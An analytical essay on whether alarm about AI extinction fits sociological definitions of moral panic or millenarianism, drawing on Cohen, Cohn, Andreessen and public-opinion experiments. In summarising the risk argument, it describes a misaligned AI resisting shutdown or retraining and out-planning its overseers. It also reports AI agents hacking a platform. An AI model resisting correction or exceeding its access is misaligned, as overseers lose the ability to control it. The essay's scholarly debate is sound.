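# Is Fear of AI Catastrophe a Moral Panic or a Millenarian Movement?

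## The two comparisons and what they claim

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, and several of the executives who run the largest AI companies, believe that future AI systems could wipe out humanity. Critics often call this belief a moral panic, a surge of public alarm about a supposed threat to society, out of proportion to the actual threat. Other critics, and sometimes the same ones, call it millenarianism, the belief in an imminent and total transformation of this world that brings collective salvation. Defenders reply that neither label addresses whether AI could kill everyone, which depends on facts about AI. Sociologists and historians developed both ideas and gave them fairly exact meanings long before anyone applied them to AI, but people arguing about AI tend to blur those meanings.

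### The belief in dispute

The belief concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The argument, roughly, is that AI companies are trying to build systems that match and then exceed people at most mental work, and success could lead to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Developers train such a system rather than writing out its goals line by line, and the training may produce goals that nobody intended. A system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist being switched off or retrained, because it would then achieve less of whatever it is pursuing. If it can also out-plan the people trying to stop it, they may not get a second attempt. The argument does not require the system to be alive or to hate anyone. *AI Risk Skepticism*, by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy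 (2023), who share the worry, surveys objections to it. In reply to the objection that superintelligence is too distant to worry about, it argues that safety methods may take even longer to develop than superintelligence itself.

For years the worry circulated mainly in the rationalist community around the internet forum LessWrong, where many of the arguments for it were developed. It entered the mainstream on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google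 DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did the computer scientists who wrote the standard AI textbook, Bill Gates, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a LessWrong post published the same day, the organisers said they hoped the statement would make it less embarrassing to voice such concerns.

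The signatures are good evidence that the worry had spread beyond the fringe, but much weaker evidence of how worried any one signatory was. The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, so someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could sign it, and so could someone who thinks extinction nearly certain.

### Moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave "moral panic" its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He studied the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth subcultures whose members scuffled at seaside resorts in the 1960s. One newspaper editor called the incidents unparalleled in English history. Within a few years, hardly anyone thought about either group.

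Cohen generalised from this case to a sequence of stages. A condition, an episode or a group of people comes to be seen as a threat to society's values and interests. The mass media present it in a stereotyped way. Editors, bishops and politicians speak out in defence of morality, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities develop ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Finally, the condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Critcher (2008) points out in *Moral Panic Analysis* that the sequence can also stop early or take a different course. In this literature, a folk devil is the person or group portrayed as the source of the threat in a moral panic, and a moral entrepreneur is someone who campaigns for society to recognise something as a threat and treat it as one.

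In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda offered a checklist in place of a sequence. Their five criteria, in Critcher's summary, are these:

- Concern: people become more worried about the behaviour of some group, and polls, press coverage or lobbying register the change.
- Hostility: they come to see that group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: at least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious and that the group is to blame for it.
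- Disproportionality: the concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant.
- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and subsides quickly, though the same issue may flare up again later.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the list omits two things that mattered to Cohen: the moral soul-searching that accompanies these episodes, and the conviction that the offending conduct is a symptom of wider decay, so that people say "it's not just this".

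Goode and Ben-Yehuda hold that the whole concept of moral panic rests on disproportionality. In his 2002 introduction to the third edition, Cohen wrote that the label does not imply that the thing feared is unreal or that the reaction is a delusion. He wanted to keep readers from taking "moral panic" to mean "false alarm", which this emphasis on disproportionality makes easy to do. He called the word "panic" unfortunate because it suggests irrationality and loss of control, but he decided to keep it.

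### Millenarianism

The second label began as a term of Christian doctrine. It referred to the belief, drawn from the Book of Revelation, that Christ would return and reign on earth for a thousand years before the Last Judgement. Anthropologists and sociologists later stretched it to cover a whole type of movement, and the historian Norman Cohn (1957), in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, gave the wider sense its best-known definition. Millenarian movements, in his account, picture a salvation that is:

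- collective, in that the faithful enjoy it as a group;
- terrestrial, in that it happens on this earth and not in some other-worldly heaven;
- imminent, in that it will come soon and suddenly;
- total, in that it utterly transforms life on earth and brings perfection, where a reformer would settle for improvement;
- miraculous, in that supernatural agencies bring it about or help to.

This definition describes a hope and does not mention disaster, although many of the medieval movements in Cohn's book expected a final massacre before the new world came. Scholars of religion distinguish catastrophic millennialism, in which the old world must be destroyed before the new one comes, from progressive millennialism, in which human effort brings the new world about by steady improvement.

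The distinction matters for AI because hopes can become millenarian as readily as fears, and scholars had compared AI forecasts of both kinds with apocalyptic religion well before 2023. Sometimes one person expresses both. The business magazine Fortune (2023) observed that Elon Musk has spoken of AI as a possible "destruction" of civilization and as the possible start of an "age of abundance". *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, applies the religious comparison to technologists who promise a grand future. According to the essay, they use this vision to dismiss present disagreements and portray anyone who opposes a small, self-chosen elite as an enemy of progress. Any test applied to people who fear AI must therefore also be applied to people who expect AI to save the world.

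### Andreessen's essay

On 6 June 2023, a week after the Statement on AI Risk, the investor Marc Andreessen made both comparisons in an essay titled *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen had co-founded the internet company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which published the essay on its website. The essay is nearly 7,000 words long and remains a convenient statement of the critics' position because it covers most of what people mean by the two labels.

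He writes that every new technology that mattered, from electric light to the internet, has set off a moral panic, and that AI is now the object of a full-blown one. He concedes that many new technologies did lead to bad outcomes, so a panic does not show that there is nothing to worry about. A panic may take "a legitimate concern" and inflate it into hysteria, which makes serious problems harder to deal with. He accepts one of the five AI risks he discusses, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and adds a sixth, that China will win the race to dominate AI. But he also calls a moral panic "by its very nature irrational", the implication that Cohen regretted. His concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges, because if panics can form around real dangers, showing that people are panicking about AI doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

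Andreessen then turns to motives, borrowing a distinction that economists draw from American Prohibition in the 1920s. The "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while the "bootleggers" stood to make money once legal sellers were gone. He argues that movements for regulation contain both groups, and that the bootleggers get what they want. His example is the American banking reform of 2010, which reformers intended to break up the largest banks but which, he says, left them larger. In AI, he casts the sincere believers in extinction as Baptists. His bootleggers include anyone who receives a salary or grant for spreading the alarm, so he is suspicious of the whole profession of AI safety researchers.

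To his credit, he says that impugning motives is not enough, and he addresses the arguments too. He argues that an AI system is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asks what observation would falsify the prediction of doom, and complains that he gets no answer. The toaster argument looks weak, because a chess program is not alive either and still picks its moves so as to win. The demand for a testable prediction has more force. Both are claims about machines, though, so evidence about how AI systems behave bears on them directly, and their merit does not depend on whether people have ever panicked about AI or anything else.

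He brings in religion only after this. California is famous for its cults, he writes, and "AI risk" has become one of them, with wealthy donors and some real industry experts among its recruits. He quotes an encyclopedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts his own glosses. The coming transformation of society is the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that alone can change the world are bans on AI and airstrikes on data centres. His gloss for the purified world that follows is simply "AI bans". This last match is a poor one, at least by Cohn's standard, because a world that has banned a technology is much like the world before it, and far from perfect. A better match, if there is one, would have to be what believers hope a well-behaved superintelligence might do for them.

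Andreessen has money at stake, which makes him a bootlegger for the other side by the standard he applies to safety researchers. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, reported on the day the essay came out that AI is core to many of the startups Andreessen invests in. Andreessen is open about this, and ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are thrilled to back as many AI builders as they can.

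The point about how Andreessen earns his living is fair, but it settles very little. It gives readers a reason to trust his unsupported claims less, but they can check the steps of his argument without trusting him. Financial interests can also follow from beliefs. An investor who thinks AI will enrich the world will put money into it, much as someone who thinks AI could end the world may take a job trying to prevent that. Nor do interests divide neatly by side, since the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement sell AI for a living. Critics of AI fears are also not alone in examining their opponents' motives. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the sceptics' arguments by the kind of mistaken thinking behind them and promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", although they later decline to say whether any particular sceptic has a hidden motive.

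### Four claims under two labels

When Andreessen calls the fear of AI a panic and a cult, he makes at least four claims. He describes the talk about AI as looking like a panic or a religion. He suggests an explanation, that it has the same causes. He wants to debunk the fear by having readers conclude that it is therefore probably false. He also predicts that the fear will lead to harm. A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others, and evidence for one may not support another.

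Checking the description means comparing speeches, press coverage, polls and believers' own writings with the two lists above. For millenarianism this is mostly a matter of careful reading. Moral panic is harder to check because its list includes disproportionality, which nobody can judge without knowing how large the threat is. That is sometimes easy, as in Cohen's imagined country with about 200 bogus asylum seekers a year, where talk of a flood would plainly be out of proportion. With AI the harm lies in the future, and the two sides disagree about how large it would be. A critic who argues that the danger must be exaggerated because this is a moral panic has already assumed the exaggeration by choosing the term.

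Explaining why people hold a belief requires evidence about who came to hold it, when, and what else was going on in their lives. Cohn traced the medieval outbreaks he studied to overpopulation, early industry and broken social ties, and found their followers among landless peasants, casual labourers and beggars. Professors and technology executives are not in that position, though Cohn also describes the Franciscan Spirituals, millenarians who came mainly from noble and merchant families. Explanations of this kind are hard to support. Garland passes on a complaint by the criminologist Paul Rock that analysts of moral panics often fail to show that the hidden anxieties they describe exist, or that these anxieties, rather than the thing people say they fear, set off the reaction. According to CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, an entry in an online scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, Cohn himself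 became convinced after he retired that psychoanalysis could not explain social phenomena. An explanation of AI fears based on hidden anxieties also has to be more convincing than a simpler one, which is that people grew alarmed in 2023 because AI had improved very fast.

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its causes are unrelated to its truth. To make one about AI, a critic would have to show that believers would fear AI just as much if it were harmless. Even this would prove only that their belief is unjustified, and an unjustified belief can still be true. To show that it is probably false, the critic needs further evidence, such as a record of similar beliefs that mostly turned out false. Resemblance alone is a poor guide to whether an alarm is warranted. Garland compares two alarms about the mistreatment of children. The panic over satanic ritual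 abuse in the early 1990s seems to have had no basis, whereas ordinary child abuse is real. He also recounts how Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were exaggerated, set out to write a book debunking the panic about child pornography on the internet. Jenkins found a large and neglected problem, and wrote a book to raise the alarm instead.

Predicting harm requires evidence about conduct, and knowing only that a movement is millenarian is almost no help. The movements in Cohn's book ranged "from the most violent aggressiveness to the mildest pacifism". The Tafurs, a band of destitute crusaders who thought their poverty destined them to take Jerusalem, looted and massacred in every city they captured, while the Franciscan Spirituals gave away their wealth and waited for an age of prayer. To predict whether a new movement will turn violent, one would have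 to compare the violent movements with the peaceful ones, find out what set them apart, and look for those features in the new one. Harm can also come through the law, without any violence by believers, as when the American panic over drugs helped to fill the prisons. People may do terrible things because of a belief in a terrible danger even when the belief is correct, so Andreessen's worry about airstrikes on data centres would deserve an answer even if he were wrong to dismiss the danger from AI.

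## Whether alarm about AI meets the criteria of a moral panic

Alarm about AI takes several forms. Some people fear extinction. Others are angry about lost jobs, data centres that strain local supplies of power and water, or chatbots they think harm children and other vulnerable users. People with one of these worries may dismiss another, and many critics who call extinction fears a panic share some of the others. These worries differ in how well they meet Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria, so a single verdict on "the AI panic" would mislead.

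### Concern and consensus

Many people were concerned about AI by 2026. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe protests in India, Britain and France, students booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, and temporary halts to data-centre construction in San Francisco, New York State and Thailand. They also cite recent polls in which most Americans opposed building more data centres, and call this opposition one of the most bipartisan issues of the November 2026 midterm elections. In another 2026 survey, 99% of visual artists disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all.

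Most of this concern is about electricity, water, work and art, and extinction seems to trouble the public much less. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked 4,800 Americans to rate possible outcomes of AI. Respondents thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and less likely to cause one within ten years. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is hard to take literally and suggests that people don't use such scales as a risk analyst would. The respondents came from an online panel and answered in June 2024, so the order of their worries is better evidence than the exact scores.

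Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to engage with how governments regulate AI, came to a similar view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They complain that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, a pattern they checked by testing messages on 1,063 people. They think extinction messages are weak because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link to their own lives. A sceptic would say more simply that people find the story hard to believe.

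Consensus is harder to judge, because nobody has settled how much agreement it takes. The sociologist Hier makes this criticism of a definition of moral panic that refers to a "significant segment" of society without making clear what would count as one. Opposition to data centres would pass most thresholds, if a majority of Americans and politicians of both parties share it. Fear of extinction would not, at least among the elites Cohen had in mind. Editors, magistrates and politicians condemned the Mods and Rockers more or less in unison, whereas prominent scientists contradict one another in public about extinction, and investors such as Andreessen write long essays against the alarm. This dispute fits Garland's account of moral panics rather well. He thinks such splits have become normal, since the targets of an outcry can now answer back, and that many potential moral panics turn into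 culture wars between groups of more equal power.

### Volatility and the idea of a technopanic

Extinction fears reached the press suddenly. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) traces the coverage from 2022. In June of that year, a Google engineer claimed that one of the company's language models was sentient, and the reaction was mostly sceptical. Over the following months, articles dealt with copyright and students who might use ChatGPT to cheat. The tone changed in February 2023, after a New York Times columnist described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. By June, Time magazine had put "The end of humanity" on its cover.

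The alarm has not subsided since. The headlines that Luccioni and LaCroix collect run to the autumn of 2026, and one of them warns that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. Neither collection counts articles, so coverage may have risen and fallen in ways that a handful of headlines cannot show. But three and a half years is a long time for a panic, and Cohen, in his 2002 introduction, thought a "permanent moral panic" was a contradiction in terms. There was also fresh news to report. In 2023 schools were worrying about essays written with ChatGPT, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Alarm that returns whenever the technology does something new looks more like a response to the news than a panic running its course.

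Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors use a looser term, "technopanic", which Adam Thierer, one of the three, had defined in 2013 as an intense response by the public, politicians and academics to a new medium or technology. Nothing in this definition requires a folk devil, a short life or even an exaggeration, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that algorithmic systems can pose real threats. An intense response to a technology that really was dangerous would therefore be a technopanic too. To recognise one in a piece of writing, they suggest looking for:

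- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times;
- repeated allusions to films such as The Terminator, together with sympathy for violent action or uprisings to stop the technology;
- calls for sweeping controls, up to surveillance of research or military intervention;
- silence about the costs of these proposals.

An accurate warning about a terrible danger could show every one of these signs. Failing to mention costs is a fault in an argument, but readers can check for it without deciding whether the writer is panicking. The authors worry that frightened legislators will pass rules that stifle useful inventions. The concern is reasonable, and how much weight it deserves depends on how good the rules are and how large the danger is.

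The psychologist Amy Orben gave a fuller account of such episodes in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). A new technology spreads, and people worry about its effects on users, especially the young. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists to investigate. The scientists have no theory to carry over from the previous technology, so they start from scratch. Before they have learned enough to guide policy, another technology arrives and attention moves on. Radio, television and video games all went through roughly this cycle.

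Worry about children and chatbots fits Orben's cycle closely, but fear of extinction fits it badly because some of the scientists who built the technology raised the alarm without waiting for politicians to ask. Orben also complains that research comes too late to show which worries were justified, so her account gives no reason to think all of them were false.

### Hostility and the missing folk devil

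A moral panic needs an enemy, and people angry about AI have found several. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and others painted "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Bereaved families and others have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicide. These targets are mostly buildings and rich companies, unlike the teenage mods and rockers whose beach fights set off a classic moral panic in 1960s Britain.

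Sociologists disagree about whether the powerful can be folk devils. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, by David, Rohloff and colleagues, describes this dispute over bankers after the 2008 financial crash. Cohen thought that corporate criminals had joined the usual folk devils. Critcher replied that bankers were too deeply embedded in the system for anyone to cast them that way for long. If Critcher is right, the same is true of AI executives, whose companies have become central to the economy.

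In the AI case, the group most like the Mods and Rockers is writers suspected of using AI, a group unconnected to fears of extinction. Luccioni and LaCroix recount how amateur detectives search texts for signs of machine writing, and how authors have lost book deals, prize nominations and jobs over the suspicion. Black and other non-white authors have suffered disproportionately, and early studies found that the detection software is biased against people writing in a second language. Students are in a similar position at universities that press them to use AI and then punish them for using it. The treatment of suspected AI users involves supposed deviants, self-appointed accusers, unreliable evidence and real penalties, so it is a good place to start looking for a classic moral panic about AI.

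Luccioni and LaCroix focus mainly on fear of extinction, which they regard as an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's model, respectable outsiders condemn a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that with AI, the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the leading companies spread the alarm, and its target is a "fictional, hyper-capable, anthropomorphic projection" of commercial software. They think the companies benefit from this. Warning that a product could destroy civilisation also advertises its power, which attracts investors. Fear of catastrophe can justify licensing rules that only large companies can afford. It also draws attention away from the energy, labour and data that the industry uses.

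In their view, the vagueness of the word "AI" helps the companies. The word covers small programs that read medical scans, chatbots, and superintelligent machines that don't exist, so it makes very different things look like one creature with a will of its own. Protesters who denounce "AI" reinforce this impression, which the companies profit from.

Garland passes on an account of record producers in the British acid house scene who tried hard to provoke alarm about Ecstasy at raves because it brought free publicity. AI company leaders could plausibly be stirring up fear for similar reasons, but Luccioni and LaCroix offer little evidence that they are the main source of extinction fears. People on LessWrong had discussed the worry for years before OpenAI or Anthropic had anything to sell. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025)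 that Hinton left Google mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues take their examples of extreme rhetoric from people such as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the newspaper columnist Peggy Noonan. None of them runs an AI company, and Yudkowsky wants to shut down the large computer clusters that these companies depend on.

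In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that profited from alarm would have had less reason to do that, though it might have wanted to control who raised the alarm and how. Calling such a machine "fictional" also assumes too much, since the dispute is about what would happen if companies built one.

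But if Luccioni and LaCroix are right and the alarm has neither outside accusers nor a human folk devil, Critcher would not call it a moral panic. He reserves the term for cases in which elites strengthen their control by scapegoating outsiders. Goode and Ben-Yehuda are more flexible about who starts a panic, but their hostility criterion still requires a group to blame. David and colleagues do describe a possible panic without devils. Swedish newspapers covered benefit fraud in intense bursts and blamed the welfare system more than individual cheats, though even in that case some people had cheated.

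Cohen did not count the scare over mad cow disease as a moral panic, because it was more about a physical danger than about anyone's morals. He added that this distinction would disappear if people came to see taking such risks as itself immoral. This has begun to happen with AI. In February 2026 a leading researcher accused technology executives of playing "Russian roulette" with humanity, which is a moral charge. But it is aimed at powerful people over a physical danger, so it resembles anger at a polluter much more than disgust at a youth subculture. Once a critic no longer requires the accusers to be outsiders and the folk devil to be human, "moral panic" means little more than "exaggerated alarm", and the critic still has to show that the alarm is exaggerated.

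### Out of proportion to what?

In *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1995, first published in 1986), Waddington explained why this is hard to show. He was criticizing *Policing the Crisis* (1978), in which Stuart Hall and colleagues argued that Britain's alarm about mugging in the early 1970s was a moral panic. They used official statistics to argue that crime had not become dramatically worse. Waddington replied that they had confused the rate at which crime was growing with the size of each increase. In an invented example, robberies rise from 100 to 150 in one year and to 210 in the next. Someone who looks only at the growth rate will see it fall from 50% to 40% and conclude that the problem is easing, but the yearly increase has gone up from 50 robberies to 60.

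Waddington's other objection, which does not depend on the figures, is that Hall and his colleagues contrasted the panic with a "sober, realistic appraisal" of crime but gave no independent measure for telling the two apart. Calling a reaction a moral panic may therefore show only that the sociologist is less worried than everyone else.

Garland thinks that researchers can often answer the factual part of the question, such as how many robberies took place. Several worries about AI also have a factual part. Employers cited AI as a reason for more than 100,000 American job cuts in 2026, according to figures that Luccioni and LaCroix quote. That is a small share of a workforce of about 170 million, so anyone who said that AI had already emptied American offices would be exaggerating, though the figure is weak evidence about jobs that AI may take later. Engineers can meter the power and water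 that data centres use, but Luccioni and LaCroix point out that poor disclosure lets the same inaccurate numbers circulate and polarise the argument. On chatbots, they cite findings that early fears about AI companions were often exaggerated, but also a growing number of lawsuits over deaths. Both could be true if chatbots severely harm a few users and leave most unharmed.

There is no such record for extinction, yet whether the alarm is excessive depends heavily on how likely extinction is. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-hundred chance that AI kills everyone means an expected toll of 80 million deaths, and almost nothing governments have done so far would count as an overreaction. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, and even slight public alarm might be excessive. Critics who find the alarm excessive and defenders who find it inadequate may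 therefore disagree only about this probability.

*Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risks in public debate, argues from the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The principle seems right, and it answers critics who dismiss a danger just because it is speculative. Pushed too far, however, it would let anyone justify alarm on almost no evidence by imagining a large enough disaster. It gives people a reason to investigate AI risk, but they still have to show that the risk is substantial.

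The size of the reaction is also in doubt, because extinction risk has received enormous press coverage but led to only modest regulation. President Biden's executive order made developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and in 2024 the governor of California vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Anyone who compares the reaction with the threat therefore has to specify whether they mean the coverage or the regulation.

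Difficulties like these led the sociologist Sheldon Ungar to argue in 2001 that moral panic theory is poorly suited to technological risks. In a passage that Garland quotes, Ungar says that moral panics usually concern the moral failings of dispossessed groups, while the risks of modern technology involve "diverse interest groups contending over relatively intractable scientific claims". Garland thinks Ungar separates the two too sharply, because arguments about physical danger often become arguments about how people ought to live. That seems true of data centres, where complaints about noise and water quickly turn into complaints about who gets rich. But the core of the extinction dispute is much as Ungar describes, with well-funded groups disagreeing about a scientific question that nobody can yet settle.

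Cohen grew dissatisfied with studying only overreaction. In his later work he described the opposite failing, denial, and divided it into three forms: claiming that nothing happened, that something happened but it was not what you think, or that what happened was not really bad. He complained that the media were easily drawn into conventional panics but would not sustain one about torture or political massacres. In *Whose side were we on?*, Cohen (2011) argued that moral panics can be good as well as bad, that sociologists always study the bad ones, and that they have to take sides. According to David and colleagues, he thought people were right to raise the alarm about climate change and pollution, among other subjects. Critcher considers a "good moral panic" a contradiction in terms.

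Other sociologists have followed Cohen in this direction. Brisman and South (2015), in *New “Folk Devils,” Denials and Climate Change*, used his ideas to analyse organised climate contrarianism, treating the people who play down a danger as the ones whose behaviour needs explaining. Rohloff (2013), in *Moral panics as civilising and decivilising processes?*, who also worked on climate change, adopted a definition of moral panic that does not presuppose an overreaction. On her definition, a critic could call alarm about AI a moral panic without implying that the alarm is excessive, so the label would lose most of its use in argument.

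A defender of AI fears could use Cohen's later work to accuse the critics of denial. But this charge has the same weakness as the charge of panic, because both assume that we already know how large the danger is. Garland observes that sociologists have terms for overreaction and underreaction but have never developed one for an appropriate reaction, although both terms depend on that concept.

Garland also gives an example of how judging whether something is a moral panic can depend on later events. Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a journalist asked three leading experts on moral panics, including Goode, whether the American response was one. They agreed that it fitted the model in most respects but refused to use the term. Garland thinks they refused mainly out of respect for the dead, but nobody yet knew how likely further attacks were either. By 2008, after several years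 of seeing what terrorists did next, other scholars were calling the response a gigantic moral panic.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Scholars of moral panics often say that an outcry directs public anger away from the real problem. An editorial in Nature made this charge in June 2023, when it urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Critics can also make this complaint without knowing how likely extinction is, because talk of extinction does damage if it crowds out concern about biased software or lost jobs, even if the danger is real.

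Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

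The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the effect on those ratings. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

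| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
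| Impact | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the critics. It narrowly misses significance after the correction, and it did not recur in June, when the researchers ran a larger experiment partly to check their earlier results. The one clearly significant effect is in the opposite direction, since the February readers of extinction headlines became more worried about immediate harms. These results make a large distracting effect on public opinion unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

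Some defenders have gone further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. But the experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines. People can rate every risk as worrying, whereas parliamentary time and research money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how people come to treat AI as human, interprets the result more carefully. It takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals' thinking, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention, the effects that the Nature editorial mostly discussed.

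Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this institutional version of the critics' argument as a claim that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. A further premise is that these effects distract from the harms AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

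They grant that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think that ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear. They point out that industry leaders have always influenced policy, and that tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play risks down. On companies' framing of the debate, they note that Google's chief executive responded at once in 2024 when its image generator produced historically false pictures, because present failures damage a brand. They cite California again, where the governor who vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill signed several others on deepfakes and similar problems. They also deny that attention is always fixed, but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

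One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The analysis is strongest on causation, where critics have tended to assume that talk of extinction caused whatever happened alongside it. It is weaker as evidence that no distraction occurred. Most of its examples come from the United States in 2023 and 2024, and a governor who signs bills on deepfakes might have signed more or stronger ones if his staff had not spent months on a bill about catastrophe. Testing this would require comparing legislatures or funding bodies that took up extinction risk with similar ones that did not.

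## Whether predictions of AI doom have the structure of a millenarian prophecy

Critics who call predictions of AI doom millenarian can draw on scholars of religion, who were studying writing about AI well before ChatGPT. But most of the writing they studied came from people who looked forward to superintelligence, and critics who use this scholarship against people who fear AI do not always notice the difference.

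### What the scholars studied

The best-known work on this question is by Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) described three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to enter it in purified bodies. He found the same features in popular science books about robots and AI. His 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, draws on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life.

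Geraci (2010) explains in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that his main texts were two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and two by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Moravec and Kurzweil saw the body as the trouble with the world, because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. They expected technology to reach a "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours, and thought people would then copy their minds into machines and live forever. They believed that, with enough computing power, these minds could even simulate the dead accurately enough to bring them back. Geraci compared these beliefs with ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, in which God defeats evil and the righteous live on in angelic bodies.

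The parallels are close, and the resurrection of the dead is hard to attribute to chance. But Geraci chose authors who promised immortality, so they tell us little about AI researchers in general. He also claims that these beliefs result from a culture steeped in Jewish and Christian ideas. That is harder to establish than the resemblance, because people without that background have also wanted to escape death. He supports the claim by comparing Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism allow robots to be sacred in their own right, and where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed early industrial robots. The comparison is suggestive, but a single contrasting country can't rule out other explanations.

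Extinction hardly figures in Geraci's account of "Apocalyptic AI", and reading the term as "AI that kills everyone" nearly reverses his meaning. Historians use "apocalyptic" to describe a hope as much as a disaster. Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature, says in Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* that "in the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative". These ancient texts encouraged persecuted people by promising them a new world.

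In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the sociologist James Hughes (2008) reviewed earlier scholarship on millennial movements from medieval peasant revolts to Marxism, then looked for the same tendencies in forecasts about technology. He was partly examining his own side, having led organisations devoted to transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds through technology. He found that very few religious movements had foretold an end with nothing after it. Even in Ragnarok, the Norse myth in which gods and humans are defeated and the earth destroyed, a new earth emerges and a few survivors live on in peace. According to Hughes, the idea of an end without redemption became popular only in more secular times, and people have imagined many more ways it could happen since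 the invention of nuclear weapons. By his account, the fear that AI will kill everyone is closer to the fear of nuclear war than to the prophecy in the Book of Revelation.

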